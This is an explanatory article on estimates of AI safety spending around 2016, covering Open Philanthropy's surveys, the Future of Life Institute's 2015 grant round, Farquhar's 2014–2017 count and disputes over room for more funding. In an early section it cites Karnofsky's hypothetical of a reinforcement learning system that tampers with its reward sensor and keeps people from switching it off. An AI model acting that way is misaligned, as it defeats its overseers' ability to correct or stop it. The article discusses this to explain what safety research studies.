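# Estimates of AI safety spending around 2016 and the claim that the field was neglected

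## What "neglected" means and what a spending estimate counts

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Around 2016, several people estimated that it received a few million dollars a year, while investors and technology companies were putting billions into building AI. Funders and career advisers took these figures as a sign that the field was neglected, and argued that an extra dollar or person would do an unusual amount of good there. Their argument depends on a particular way of comparing charitable causes, and on estimates that different people made by different rules.

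### AI safety and its neighbours

Technical AI safety research tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Holden Karnofsky, who led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave an example in a 2016 post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In a video game, with the score as its reward, it learns to play well. A far more capable system acting in the wider world could get more reward by altering the sensor that reports it and by keeping people from switching it off. Tests might miss this behaviour because it could appear only once the system was sophisticated and had plenty of real-world data.

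Strategy research looks at how the arrival of powerful AI might unfold and what governments, companies and scientists could do in each case. Policy work turns that research into advice on laws and institutions. Open Philanthropy's 2015 write-up, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, listed all of this as work a donor could fund: technical research, research in law, ethics, economics and policy, and education. So from the start, AI safety spending could include the salaries of lawyers as well as technical researchers.

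AI ethics is a separate research tradition, concerned mostly with harm to people from systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and decisions for which nobody is accountable. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) argues that the two fields diagnose failures differently. Safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social and technical systems that reproduce old inequities. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and found that about 45% matched only safety terms, 46% matched only ethics terms, and fewer than 10% matched both.

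AI safety and AI ethics overlap more in subject matter than in vocabulary. Both study why a model's decisions are hard to explain, which safety researchers call interpretability and ethics researchers call transparency. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance across 3,555 papers. They also describe the two fields as rivals for scarce attention and funding, so deciding which papers or projects count as "safety" can affect who gets funding.

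Five organisations come up again and again in the estimates.

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does technical research. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and it turned to the dangers in 2005, according to Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which has since closed, was a research group at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the subject widely known.
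- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and others started in 2014, and it distributed the field's first large gift.
- Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made AI risk a priority in 2016 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.
- 80,000 Hours gives career advice and ranks the world's problems by how much good an additional person could do on each.

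Most of the people who estimated AI safety spending around 2016 have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and labour do the most good, so the size of the field mattered a lot to them.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* gives the funder's three criteria for choosing causes. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention and money the problem already receives. Tractability is whether extra funding can lead to significant progress. 80,000 Hours uses the same scheme but calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".

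Coefficient Giving has slightly broadened whose attention it counts when judging whether a cause is neglected. An older statement of its criteria focused mainly on other major philanthropists, while the current page also includes businesses and governments. A cause that businesses or governments support but major philanthropists overlook could therefore look neglected under the older criteria but not the current ones.

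The preference for small fields comes from assuming diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar achieves less than the one before. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of mass immunisation of children, which is among the most effective things anyone can do for global health. Governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor is unlikely to find a top opportunity there. In an empty field, the good opportunities are still available. Trying a problem that no one has worked on can also be informative, because it may turn out to be easier than people suppose.

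Funders hope to find large problems that have almost no donors and a cheap remedy, as lead poisoning did. It causes more than 1.5 million deaths a year, by Coefficient Giving's figures, and before 2024 it received only $10–15 million a year in philanthropy. After a study found lead in turmeric in Bangladesh and the local authorities acted, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%.

AI safety in 2016 matched that pattern in its size and, if its advocates were right, in its importance, but nobody had anything like the turmeric result for it. 80,000 Hours adds two cautions that apply here. Neglect is a good sign only if other people are ignoring the problem for bad reasons, and they may have looked into it and rightly concluded that nothing would help. Returns might also increase at very small scales, so that the first few researchers each achieve less than those who join later.

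### What an estimator has to decide

Anyone estimating AI safety spending must first decide what to count. One approach is to count only people who say they work on AI safety. Sebastian Farquhar did this in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts. He included organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the danger that AI far more capable than humans destroys humanity or its prospects. He left out research on verification, auditing and transparency that computer scientists did for other reasons. He also left out near-term policy work, explaining that its relevance was hard to judge and its budgets were hard to get.

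The alternative is to count all research that might help, whatever its motive. 80,000 Hours calls such work indirect effort and gives the example of ageing, which few institutes set out to prevent, though general biomedical research probably produces most of the progress on it. 80,000 Hours normally counts only deliberate effort and accounts for indirect effort under solvability, because doubling the deliberate effort will achieve less if other research is already solving much of the problem. A narrow count is therefore legitimate, but anyone who uses it has to lower their estimate of solvability to account for indirect effort. They must also define the problem the same way when judging each factor. A person who judges importance by everything that could go wrong with AI, and neglectedness by the budgets of a few institutes, will make the cause look better than it is.

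The same set of research papers can yield a count of thousands or dozens, depending on what counts as AI safety. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put the reliability of more limited systems in a separate class. A permissive first pass found 3,172 safety papers, and a second pass, which kept only those with safety as a main concern, left 2,182. Only 28 of those were mainly about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. That number understates work on catastrophic risks, because the corpus leaves out preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears.

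A spending estimate depends just as much on whether it counts money when it is pledged, awarded or paid out. In January 2015 Elon Musk announced that he was "committing $10M" to research on keeping AI beneficial, with FLI to distribute the money (Siegel 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). By July FLI had chosen 37 research teams and planned to award them about $7 million over up to three years (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). FLI held back another $4 million for later. These amounts total more than $10 million because Open Philanthropy had also contributed to the first round.

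Counting gifts when they were announced gives $10 million for 2015, while counting awards gives about $7 million, which includes some money from Open Philanthropy. Farquhar wanted to record money when researchers spent it. Because university administrations take months to pass grants on, he assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. The table applies his schedule to the first round.

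| When the money counts | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On announcement (Musk's gift) | $10m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On award (FLI's first round) | about $7m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On spending (FLI's first round) | 0 | about $2.6m | about $2.2m | about $2.2m |

The zero for 2015 is a simplification, since most projects were due to start by September of that year. Farquhar put all AI safety spending in 2015 at $3.3 million. Counting Musk's gift when it was announced would have made that total four times as large.

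The same gift also funded work that may fall outside the field, depending on how the field is defined. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that Musk advised, said that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy, but it gave no exact split (CSER, 2015). The 37 projects included a study of AI's economic effects and another on human control of weapons. Someone estimating only technical safety spending would have to go through the list and count less than the full sum.

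An estimate can also count the same money more than once. FHI and CSER received £1 million from FLI's programme, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). A careless estimate would count that sum three times, in Musk's gift, in FLI's grants and in the institutes' budgets. Farquhar listed the joint Oxford–Cambridge centre only under FHI and warned that some double counting might remain.

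Pledges have since grown much larger, which makes it harder to estimate spending from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation to several causes, including technical work on society's resilience to AI. The total does not show how much will go to that work or in which year it will be spent.

An estimator must then decide whose money to include. Philanthropy is the easiest to count because foundations publish their grants, while companies seldom publish what they spend on safety research. Farquhar asked researchers how much of their time they spent on it and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. He thought Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, which at his rate comes to roughly $1 million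 a year. Universities and governments also pay for relevant work, often under other headings.

An estimator can also count people instead of dollars. When researchers left MIRI or FHI for DeepMind or OpenAI, recorded spending jumped because companies pay much more, though the number of people working on the problem had not changed. Farquhar estimated that such a move could multiply a researcher's cost by about ten. Counting people avoids that distortion, but it gives a student and a senior scientist equal weight and leaves out computing. Converting between the two measures is also imprecise. The scoring table in 80,000 Hours' framework equates 1,000 full-time staff with $100 million a year, but at Farquhar's company rate the same staff would cost $300 million. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* currently counts people, and puts the number working on AI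 alignment and control at around 1,000.

### Three claims that people run together

When people called AI safety neglected, they could mean that it received little money, that it received little compared with AI capabilities, or that more money would do an unusual amount of good. Each claim needs different evidence.

The claim that little money went to AI safety is the easiest to check, and for the mid-2010s it holds under most of the choices above. MIRI and FHI did almost all the work in 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them, by Farquhar's count. Even with Musk's whole gift added to 2015, that year's total would be about $13 million. The field would look large only if the count included a good deal of mainstream computer science.

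Comparing safety with capabilities also requires an estimate of capabilities spending, and it is again unclear what to count. The AI Impacts site gave a provisional figure of about $5 billion for equity deals with AI startups in 2016, hundreds of times any estimate of safety spending for that year. Safety spending can also grow while shrinking relative to investment in AI, as it would if safety budgets grew tenfold and AI investment grew a hundredfold.

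A small spending total does not by itself show that more money would do unusual good. There also have to be useful projects, people able to carry them out, and no one else about to fund them. Karnofsky called the cause "highly neglected, particularly by philanthropists", but said in the same post that he saw few grants ready to make and that tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He also thought well-funded AI laboratories might end up pursuing every relevant line of work themselves, in which case a donor's money would add little.

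The grants that followed show that even in a small field, the value of a grant can be doubtful. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research. Campos and Schiff recount a harsher objection to its later $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics held that the money had helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so had added to the danger. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say in how the company approached safety.

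## Open Philanthropy's survey of 2015 and its judgement of 2016

Open Philanthropy began looking into AI risk partly because few philanthropists seemed to be paying attention to it. Its 2015 write-up was a "shallow investigation", the organisation's term for a brief look at a cause before deciding how to prioritise further research. Staff read the main literature, talked to several senior computer scientists and went to a conference, then described what they knew about who else was working on the problem.

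### Five organisations and two figures

The write-up named one large funder, Elon Musk, and five organisations. Staff had a revenue or budget figure for only two of the five.

| Organisation | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | not available (new) | |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | about $1 million | annual budget, 2013 |
| Future of Life Institute | not available (new) | |
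| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,237,557 | donations received, 2014 |
| One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, Stanford | not available (new) | |

There is no total for the field. The two figures add up to about $2.2 million, but that is not a year's spending on AI safety. FHI's figure, a budget of about £700,000, comes from the notes of a conversation in April 2014 and covers all the institute's work, including work on dangers other than AI. MIRI's figure is for donations, which may be more or less than it spent. Its donations were slightly higher in 2013, but only because one donor gave about $525,000, so a single gift could change the apparent size of the field by almost a quarter. Farquhar's count for the two institutes in 2014 was about half a million dollars lower than the $2.2 million sum.

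The most important gap in the table is in the entry for FLI. Musk's $10 million was about to pass through FLI, but Open Philanthropy recorded the gift separately, under funders, so a total of the organisations' figures would omit the largest sum in the field.

Open Philanthropy concluded that few researchers were dedicated to the problem and that very little of the work came from anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. It also thought that MIRI and FHI had given less attention to deliberate misuse of AI, for instance by governments, than to loss of control, although misuse might matter just as much.

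### The Future of Life Institute's grant round

Musk announced his gift after a three-day conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. FLI then invited proposals on many subjects. The computer science topics included proving that a system has certain properties, securing it against manipulation and keeping it under human control once it is running. FLI also asked for work on legal liability, autonomous weapons, privacy and unemployment, and for plans for a research centre on AI policy.

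At the end of March, Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had received about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total. FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter of the applicants to submit full proposals by 17 May. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives a slightly higher total of $105 million for the requests.

FLI had far less than that to give. Musk's contribution to this round was limited to $6 million, and the terms required FLI to pay it out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Since some projects would last only one or two years, FLI would struggle to commit the whole sum. Howie Lempel, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, read the first-round applications with the help of Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised the organisation. They found that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded.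 In May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. It settled on $1,186,000 after the review panel met in late June.

FLI made 37 grants. By far the largest, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for the joint Oxford–Cambridge policy centre. Another 32 grants, worth about $4.8 million in total, paid for research projects. Their median was about $130,000, and they ranged from $20,000 to $342,727. The largest of these went to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for work on teaching AI systems human values. The last four grants, about $450,000 in total, paid for workshops and education. A small grant could be enough to keep a project going. AI Impacts, the site that later published Farquhar's count, received $49,310. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that this and $8,700 from FHI would pay for a part-time researcher until September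 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

About $4.0 million, or 60% of the money, went to 25 technical AI safety projects. This count excludes the policy centre, the four workshop and education grants, and seven of the 32 projects, which dealt with law, policy, economics, research ethics, forecasting or strategy. Some of the 25 are borderline. One grant of $200,000 paid for a study of threats that AI poses to the financial system, and another of the same size paid for work on faster ways to verify machines under AI control. A count restricted to dangers from superintelligent machines would probably leave out both.

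Even the total is uncertain. The recommended amounts that FLI published for each grant add up to $6.7 million. The annual report gives $7.1 million, close to the $7.2 million combined total of Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's grant. FLI's current page on the round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The rule about equal yearly payments may explain part of the difference.

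Counting grants by when they were paid gives another possible figure for 2015. FLI spent $2.9 million that year, and 89% of it, or about $2.6 million, went to research grants, mostly as first instalments. FLI did not give a further $2 million of Musk's gift, which went to ten more projects, until July 2018, according to *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018).

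### What the surplus of applications shows

Applicants asked for ten times Musk's whole gift and about fifteen times what FLI awarded. The roughly $90 million in unmet requests does not show that AI safety was short of that much money, because research funders turn down most applicants in well-funded fields too, and people who hear of a new source of money will ask for it.

The surplus does show that hundreds of researchers were willing to work on the subject at short notice if paid. That was useful to know in 2015, because Open Philanthropy had spent some time trying to understand why mainstream computer scientists had taken so little interest. Its write-up mentioned the applications when discussing whether progress was possible, but did not treat them as a measure of how much money the field lacked.

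Open Philanthropy's contribution is a better guide to unmet demand. Its backers had billions of dollars to give, it had access to all the proposals and the panel's written reports, and it stopped at $1,186,000 because that was enough to fund every proposal the panel had placed among the strongest. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimates that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line before Open Philanthropy contributed. So the strong proposals that Musk's $6 million could not cover needed about a fifth of that amount. Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals than it had expected from FLI's poll of the reviewers.

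There are reasons to think that a richer competition would have found more good work.

- FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and it limited overhead costs to 15%. Several applicants thought about withdrawing. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did withdraw, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets was part of the reason. It also found that deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.
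- Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.
- The ranking depended on who did the reviewing. Amodei argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round, ten of them did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's impression was that none of the ten would have advanced without him.

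All three points suggest that the $1.2 million top-up underestimates unmet demand, but none of them raises the estimate anywhere near $90 million.

Relabelled work is harder to allow for. When money becomes available for a new subject, researchers can describe their existing work in its vocabulary without changing what they do. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more concerned that some proposals did this, though it mostly avoided naming projects and did not say how many. If a large share of the 300 applications came from people relabelling their work, the sums they requested are a poor measure of how much new safety research needed funding. Any grants they won would also make AI safety spending look larger without adding any safety research.

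Some of the real safety work would probably have gone ahead without FLI, too. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the round before leading Open Philanthropy's AI programme, reviewed the 37 projects a year and a half later. He thought four seemed particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising enough for Open Philanthropy to consider funding, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the round. Another eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism community who would probably have pursued similar projects anyway. Dewey had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements. Still, he identified only 13 of the 37 as promising additions, so the $7 million is a poor measure of how much the round added to the field.

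### Karnofsky's case that the cause was neglected

When Karnofsky announced in May 2016 that AI risk would be a major priority, he devoted a section of his post to neglectedness. He relied on the 2015 survey. He wrote that Open Philanthropy planned to publish a new survey, which he expected to be largely consistent with the old one.

He began with the organisations dedicated to reducing the risks. There were only a few, and most had ties to effective altruism. After talking to people over the previous few months, he believed that some had substantial room for more funding, but he did not name them or say how much they could use. The organisations' staff also overlapped very little with people who had experience in mainstream AI research. His team's interviews with AI researchers it did not already know well give this some support. The team had held 25 by then, making a particular effort to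 reach sceptics, and most of those interviewed did not seem to have spent much time on the question.

Karnofsky attributed this to incentives. He wanted top AI researchers to help lead the thinking about the dangers, but he felt that their field's culture and institutions gave them little reason to. He acknowledged that a few private laboratories had said informally that they cared about the subject and that many strong academics had applied to FLI, but he considered the amount of dedicated technical work small "compared to the extent of open technical questions". He saw a similar gap in policy, where he wanted more institutions to work out how governments, companies and scientists should respond if very powerful AI seemed to be approaching.

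Open Philanthropy defines neglectedness only by what a problem already receives, but Karnofsky compared the work under way with the work he thought worth doing. By his standard, a field can grow a great deal and still count as neglected, because answering old questions tends to raise new ones. His judgement also depended on his view of tractability, since an open question is a gap for a funder only if someone could make progress on it.

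Karnofsky's last reason, and the easiest to check, was the shortage of funders. Musk had paid for most of FLI's programme, but he was now putting his time and significant money into OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI research company. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. Government agencies interested in the subject seemed heavily constrained, and individual donors gave less or cared about other parts of the problem.

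Whether Musk's move reduced funding for AI safety depends on how one classifies OpenAI. Its backers had pledged $1 billion for AI research in general, though Karnofsky mentioned its efforts to reduce the risks. If even a small part of that pledge counted as safety spending, Musk was now giving the field more than before. For MIRI or a university research group, though, a large donor had turned his attention elsewhere. The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, is a possible exception to Karnofsky's claim about private funders. A new Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge bore its name, and later in 2016 the trust helped fund Stuart Russell's new AI safety centre at Berkeley.

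Karnofsky's verdict of "highly neglected" was qualitative. His section on neglectedness contains no estimate of what the field spent, and the survey behind it gave figures for two budgets and Musk's gift. Farquhar's total for 2016, $6.6 million, did not appear until 2017. A map of people and funders may well have been more useful to a grantmaker than a total, because it showed that few machine learning experts were involved and that policy institutions were largely absent.

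Such a verdict does not specify the level of funding at which the cause would stop being neglected. A year later, Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, said that neglectedness "still looks really high", because few other funders had arrived. He had thought it quite possible that the growing attention to AI would draw in many more. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy had become a large funder. It had given $5.5 million to Russell's centre, its biggest grant in the field at that point, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). That grant was worth more than three quarters of everything FLI had awarded in 2015. A funder deciding whether its help is still needed can reasonably look only at what others give, but a new donor or a person choosing a career would have to count Open Philanthropy's money as well.

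### The dispute over room for more funding

Some would-be donors had already drawn the opposite conclusion from the events of 2015. Topher Hallquist, explaining his own donations for that year, wrote that Musk's gift had made it harder to find room for more funding. Since it was also difficult to tell which organisations were effective, he saw a strong case for waiting to see what the new money achieved.

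Gaensbauer (2016) took up Hallquist's doubt in *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain*, published in the same month as Karnofsky's announcement. He thought it made little sense to ask how much more money the whole field could use before anyone had settled what the field was. Room for more funding is a fairly clear idea for one charity with a budget and a plan, but for AI safety he had to start from a list of organisations. He used the researcher Andrew Critch's 2015 map of groups working on existential risk.

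The range could be wide even for one organisation. MIRI had raised about $1 million a year in the past and was planning a budget of $1,825,000 for 2016, but its director, Nate Soares, also had plans for using up to $6 million in a year. That figure, more than three times the planned budget, came from the organisation that would have received the money.

Most of FHI's funding was restricted to research, so it depended on private donors to pay its operations staff. CSER's director described the same difficulty. Both institutes could therefore be short of money for operations while their research budgets were healthy, and a total for the field would not show that shortage.

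Gaensbauer guessed that the organisations on the map, and a few closely related ones such as AI Impacts, could have made productive use of $10–25 million in 2016. He called this conservative, because other people were doing relevant research and the organisations could probably have thought of further uses for the money. Farquhar later put total spending at $6.6 million, which implies that the field could have used about one and a half to four times what it spent. But Gaensbauer did not show how he reached his range, and he thought that nobody outside the field could estimate it reasonably. He had heard people suggest a trillion dollars as the right level of funding, but dismissed that as impractical while no one had a plan for spending even $100 million.

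A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum sharply questioned the basis for Gaensbauer's claim that FLI could easily have given away more than twice as much as it had. The commenter argued that Open Philanthropy had looked at the same applications, had added enough to pay for the grants it thought worth making, and would have given more if it had seen more of them. The commenter's figures of $5 million from FLI and $1 million from Open Philanthropy were slightly off, but the correct ones support the same argument. The argument does not prove that FLI had run out of good projects, because it leaves out the applicants who withdrew and the pressure to keep budgets small. It does put the burden on Gaensbauer to say which rejected proposals deserved money, which he had not done.

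Another reader worried that the field would grow too fast. The reader argued that if a field with at most a hundred trained researchers suddenly hired a thousand more people, the newcomers would overwhelm the experienced researchers and publish more than anyone could read. Gaensbauer expected money to grow faster than the number of projects ready for it, since organisations would hesitate to expand without knowing whether the funding would last. He thought funding might reach $100 million in 2017 or 2018, but said it could just as easily not.

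He cared about the answer because people were already using it to plan their careers. A computer scientist who believed that AI safety was short of money might take a well-paid software job and donate part of the salary, which effective altruists call earning to give. One who believed that the field had enough money but too few researchers would do better to join it. If too many donors decided that Musk and Open Philanthropy were already providing enough money, a small organisation that depended on individual gifts might close.

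## Sebastian Farquhar's count of spending from 2014 to 2017

Nobody arguing in 2016 about room for more funding had a total for what the field was already spending. Sebastian Farquhar of the Global Priorities Project, a research group linked to effective altruism, produced one at the start of 2017. The Centre for Effective Altruism published the count on its blog on 1 February, and AI Impacts reprinted it later that month. FLI, whose grants make up a large part of the figures, funded the research project that the count came from.

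Farquhar wanted to show how the field divided its money among different kinds of work and where it might have blind spots. His total for 2016 became the figure that other people quoted, though he had not set out to test whether AI safety was neglected. The table gives his published estimates in millions of dollars.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
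| Technical work at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical work at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| **All technical work** | **0.95** | **2.35** | **4.66** | **5.66** |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | not yet known |
| **Total** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** | **9.09** |

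The total for 2014 is MIRI's budget plus FHI's. Spending roughly doubled in each of the next two years, and by 2016 technical work made up 71% of the total. Rationality training means courses in reasoning and judgement, which the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran for people in the field and others.

### How Farquhar built the total

Farquhar started by listing projects that described themselves as AI safety work and projects that people in the field pointed out to him. Where only part of an organisation worked on safety, he estimated the share from its mix of projects. His public data table has 45 rows, 34 of which are grants from FLI's 2015 round. The table omits the round's other three grants, on regulating autonomous systems, on autonomous weapons and on the future of work, presumably because he regarded them as near-term policy.

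Farquhar then needed a budget for each row in each year. MIRI had published figures of $950,000 for 2014, $1.65 million for 2015 and about $1.75 million for 2016, and expected to spend $2–2.2 million in 2017 (MIRI 2016). FHI's $700,000 for 2016 came from a conversation. For new university centres, he worked from the announcements and entered small sums for the first year, such as $50,000 for Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. He entered $20,000 for a group at Yale studying the global politics of AI, and labelled it a guess.

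FLI had published the size of each grant but not when the researchers would spend it, so Farquhar applied his spending schedule to almost all of the grants, with nothing spent in 2015 and 37% in 2016. For example, Russell's own FLI grant of $342,727 adds about $127,000 to the total for 2016 and $106,000 to the forecast for 2017. Farquhar took the percentages from aggregate data and warned that they would be wrong for individual grants. The exception to the schedule is the grant for the joint Oxford–Cambridge policy centre, for which he entered $130,000 in 2015 and $500,000 in each of the next two years.

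Farquhar seems to have applied the same percentages to FLI's own events. FLI spent about $145,000 on conferences in 2015, mainly on the January meeting in Puerto Rico. He entered nothing for FLI's conferences in 2015 and $50,000 in 2016, which is close to 37% of that sum. If he calculated the figure this way, he moved money that FLI had already spent into later years. The amounts are too small to affect the total much.

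Companies published nothing comparable, so Farquhar talked to some of their researchers and to people outside about how much time went to AI safety. He valued that time at $300,000 per full-time researcher. For DeepMind, he counted one established researcher and three new hires, and entered $1.0 million. He guessed that one person at OpenAI worked on safety full time and another half time, which comes to $450,000. For Google Brain, another of Google's AI research groups, he entered $150,000 for about half of one person's time.

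Sorting the 2016 entries by the evidence behind them shows how much of the $6.56 million he could document.

| Entry | Basis for the figure | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 33 FLI grants | published awards, multiplied by 37% | $1.81m |
| MIRI | its own published budget | $1.75m |
| DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain | guesses about researchers' time, at $300,000 a year | $1.60m |
| FHI | a conversation | $0.70m |
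| Joint Oxford–Cambridge centre | the announcement of its FLI grant | $0.50m |
| Five smaller entries | announcements, FLI's accounts and a guess | $0.21m |

Only MIRI's entry, a little over a quarter of the total, comes directly from an organisation's own statement of its spending that year. The FLI grant amounts are nearly as well documented, but the timing of the grants is an assumption.

### Checking MIRI and the companies

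MIRI's tax returns confirm its entries in Farquhar's count. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, in ProPublica's database of American non-profits' filings, lists expenses of $947,787 for 2014, $1,652,563 for 2015 and $1,764,736 for 2016. Farquhar's forecast of $2.0 million for 2017 was also close to the $2.1 million that MIRI spent. If he had counted donations instead of spending, he would have been much further off, because MIRI raised $5.8 million in contributions in 2017 and kept most of it in reserve.

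Farquhar probably counted MIRI's main FLI grant twice, though. MIRI (2015) had told its donors that FLI grants would pay for about $100,000 of its 2016 budget, and he included both that whole budget and a separate row of about $90,000 for the grant. Without that row, the total is $6.47 million.

MIRI accounted for 54% of all spending in 2014, half in 2015 and 28% in 2016. Farquhar knew of no other non-profit doing technical research, so the non-profit row in his table covers only MIRI. In 2016, MIRI made up about 40% of technical spending. He described its agenda as relatively focused, with little emphasis on deep learning. That year MIRI began a second agenda, this one on machine learning, and expected to spend about half its time on it.

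Farquhar put MIRI's whole budget in the technical row, including the parts that did not pay researchers. In its plan for 2016, MIRI budgeted $850,000 of $1,825,000 to pay research staff and contractors. The rest was for administrators, rent and other running costs, and research events. Including these costs is consistent with how Farquhar treated companies, since his $300,000 also covered overheads and computing.

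The DeepMind figure is probably too high for 2016, whatever the right cost per researcher. Farquhar's $1.0 million would pay for more than three people for a full year, but his count of three or four full-time safety researchers was for the end of the year, and he added in a footnote that most of the new hires had only just arrived. If so, DeepMind spent closer to the $400,000 he estimated for 2015, and the total for the field falls to about $6.0 million. He also estimated that OpenAI spent $150,000 on safety in 2015, although Musk and his co-founders announced the organisation only that December.

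The $300,000 rate, however, may be too low. DeepMind spent £104.7 million ($137 million) on staff and related costs in 2016, according to its accounts, as reported in Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*. It had about 400 people that December, according to Business Insider India's *Alphabet's DeepMind unit could be expanded to 1,000 people* (2016), which works out to roughly $340,000 per person. DeepMind paid a further £41.1 million for services that included buildings and running its computers. Including those services raises the figure to about $480,000 per person, which is a fairer comparison because the $300,000 rate is meant to cover overheads and computing. These averages include staff who were not researchers.

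Salary evidence supports the same conclusion for large companies. Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, reported that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year there in salary and stock. That would use up Farquhar's whole allowance before any spending on computers. OpenAI, then a non-profit, could not offer stock. It spent about $11 million in 2016 and employed 52 people, or about $216,000 each, though many did not work there for the full year. Its pay ranged from $1.9 million for its research director, Ilya Sutskever, to less than $200,000 for some other listed staff. The cost of a small safety team therefore depended heavily on who was in it.

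### How far the 2016 figure depends on the assumptions

Doubling the assumed cost of a company researcher to $600,000, a generous figure because it exceeds the DeepMind average, raises estimated company spending for 2016 from $1.6 million to $3.2 million and the year's total to $8.16 million.

The other large assumption is the timing of FLI's money. If Farquhar had recorded every FLI grant in the year it was awarded, his 2016 total would have been $4.25 million, without the $1.81 million from the 33 grants and the $500,000 for the joint centre. His 2015 total would have included the full value of those awards, $6.38 million, instead of the $130,000 he had entered there for the joint centre.

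A count that records grants in the year they were awarded should do so for every funder. Open Philanthropy awarded Russell's centre $5,555,550 over five years in August 2016, and Farquhar counted $50,000 of it for that year. Counting the whole grant in 2016 more than offsets the fall caused by moving FLI's money.

| Method (millions of dollars) | Total, 2015 | Total, 2016 | Technical work, 2016 |
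|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's assumptions | 3.28 | 6.56 | 4.66 |
| $600,000 for each company researcher | 3.98 | 8.16 | 6.26 |
| FLI grants counted when awarded | 9.53 | 4.25 | 3.40 |
| FLI's grants and Russell's centre both counted when awarded | 9.53 | 9.76 | 8.91 |

"A few million dollars" is a fair description of the field's spending in 2016 on the first three lines, and the fourth is still below $10 million. Combining the higher company cost with the strictest counting of awards gives $11.4 million. That total counts five years of a university centre's money as a single year's spending, so it is a poor guide to how much work was going on.

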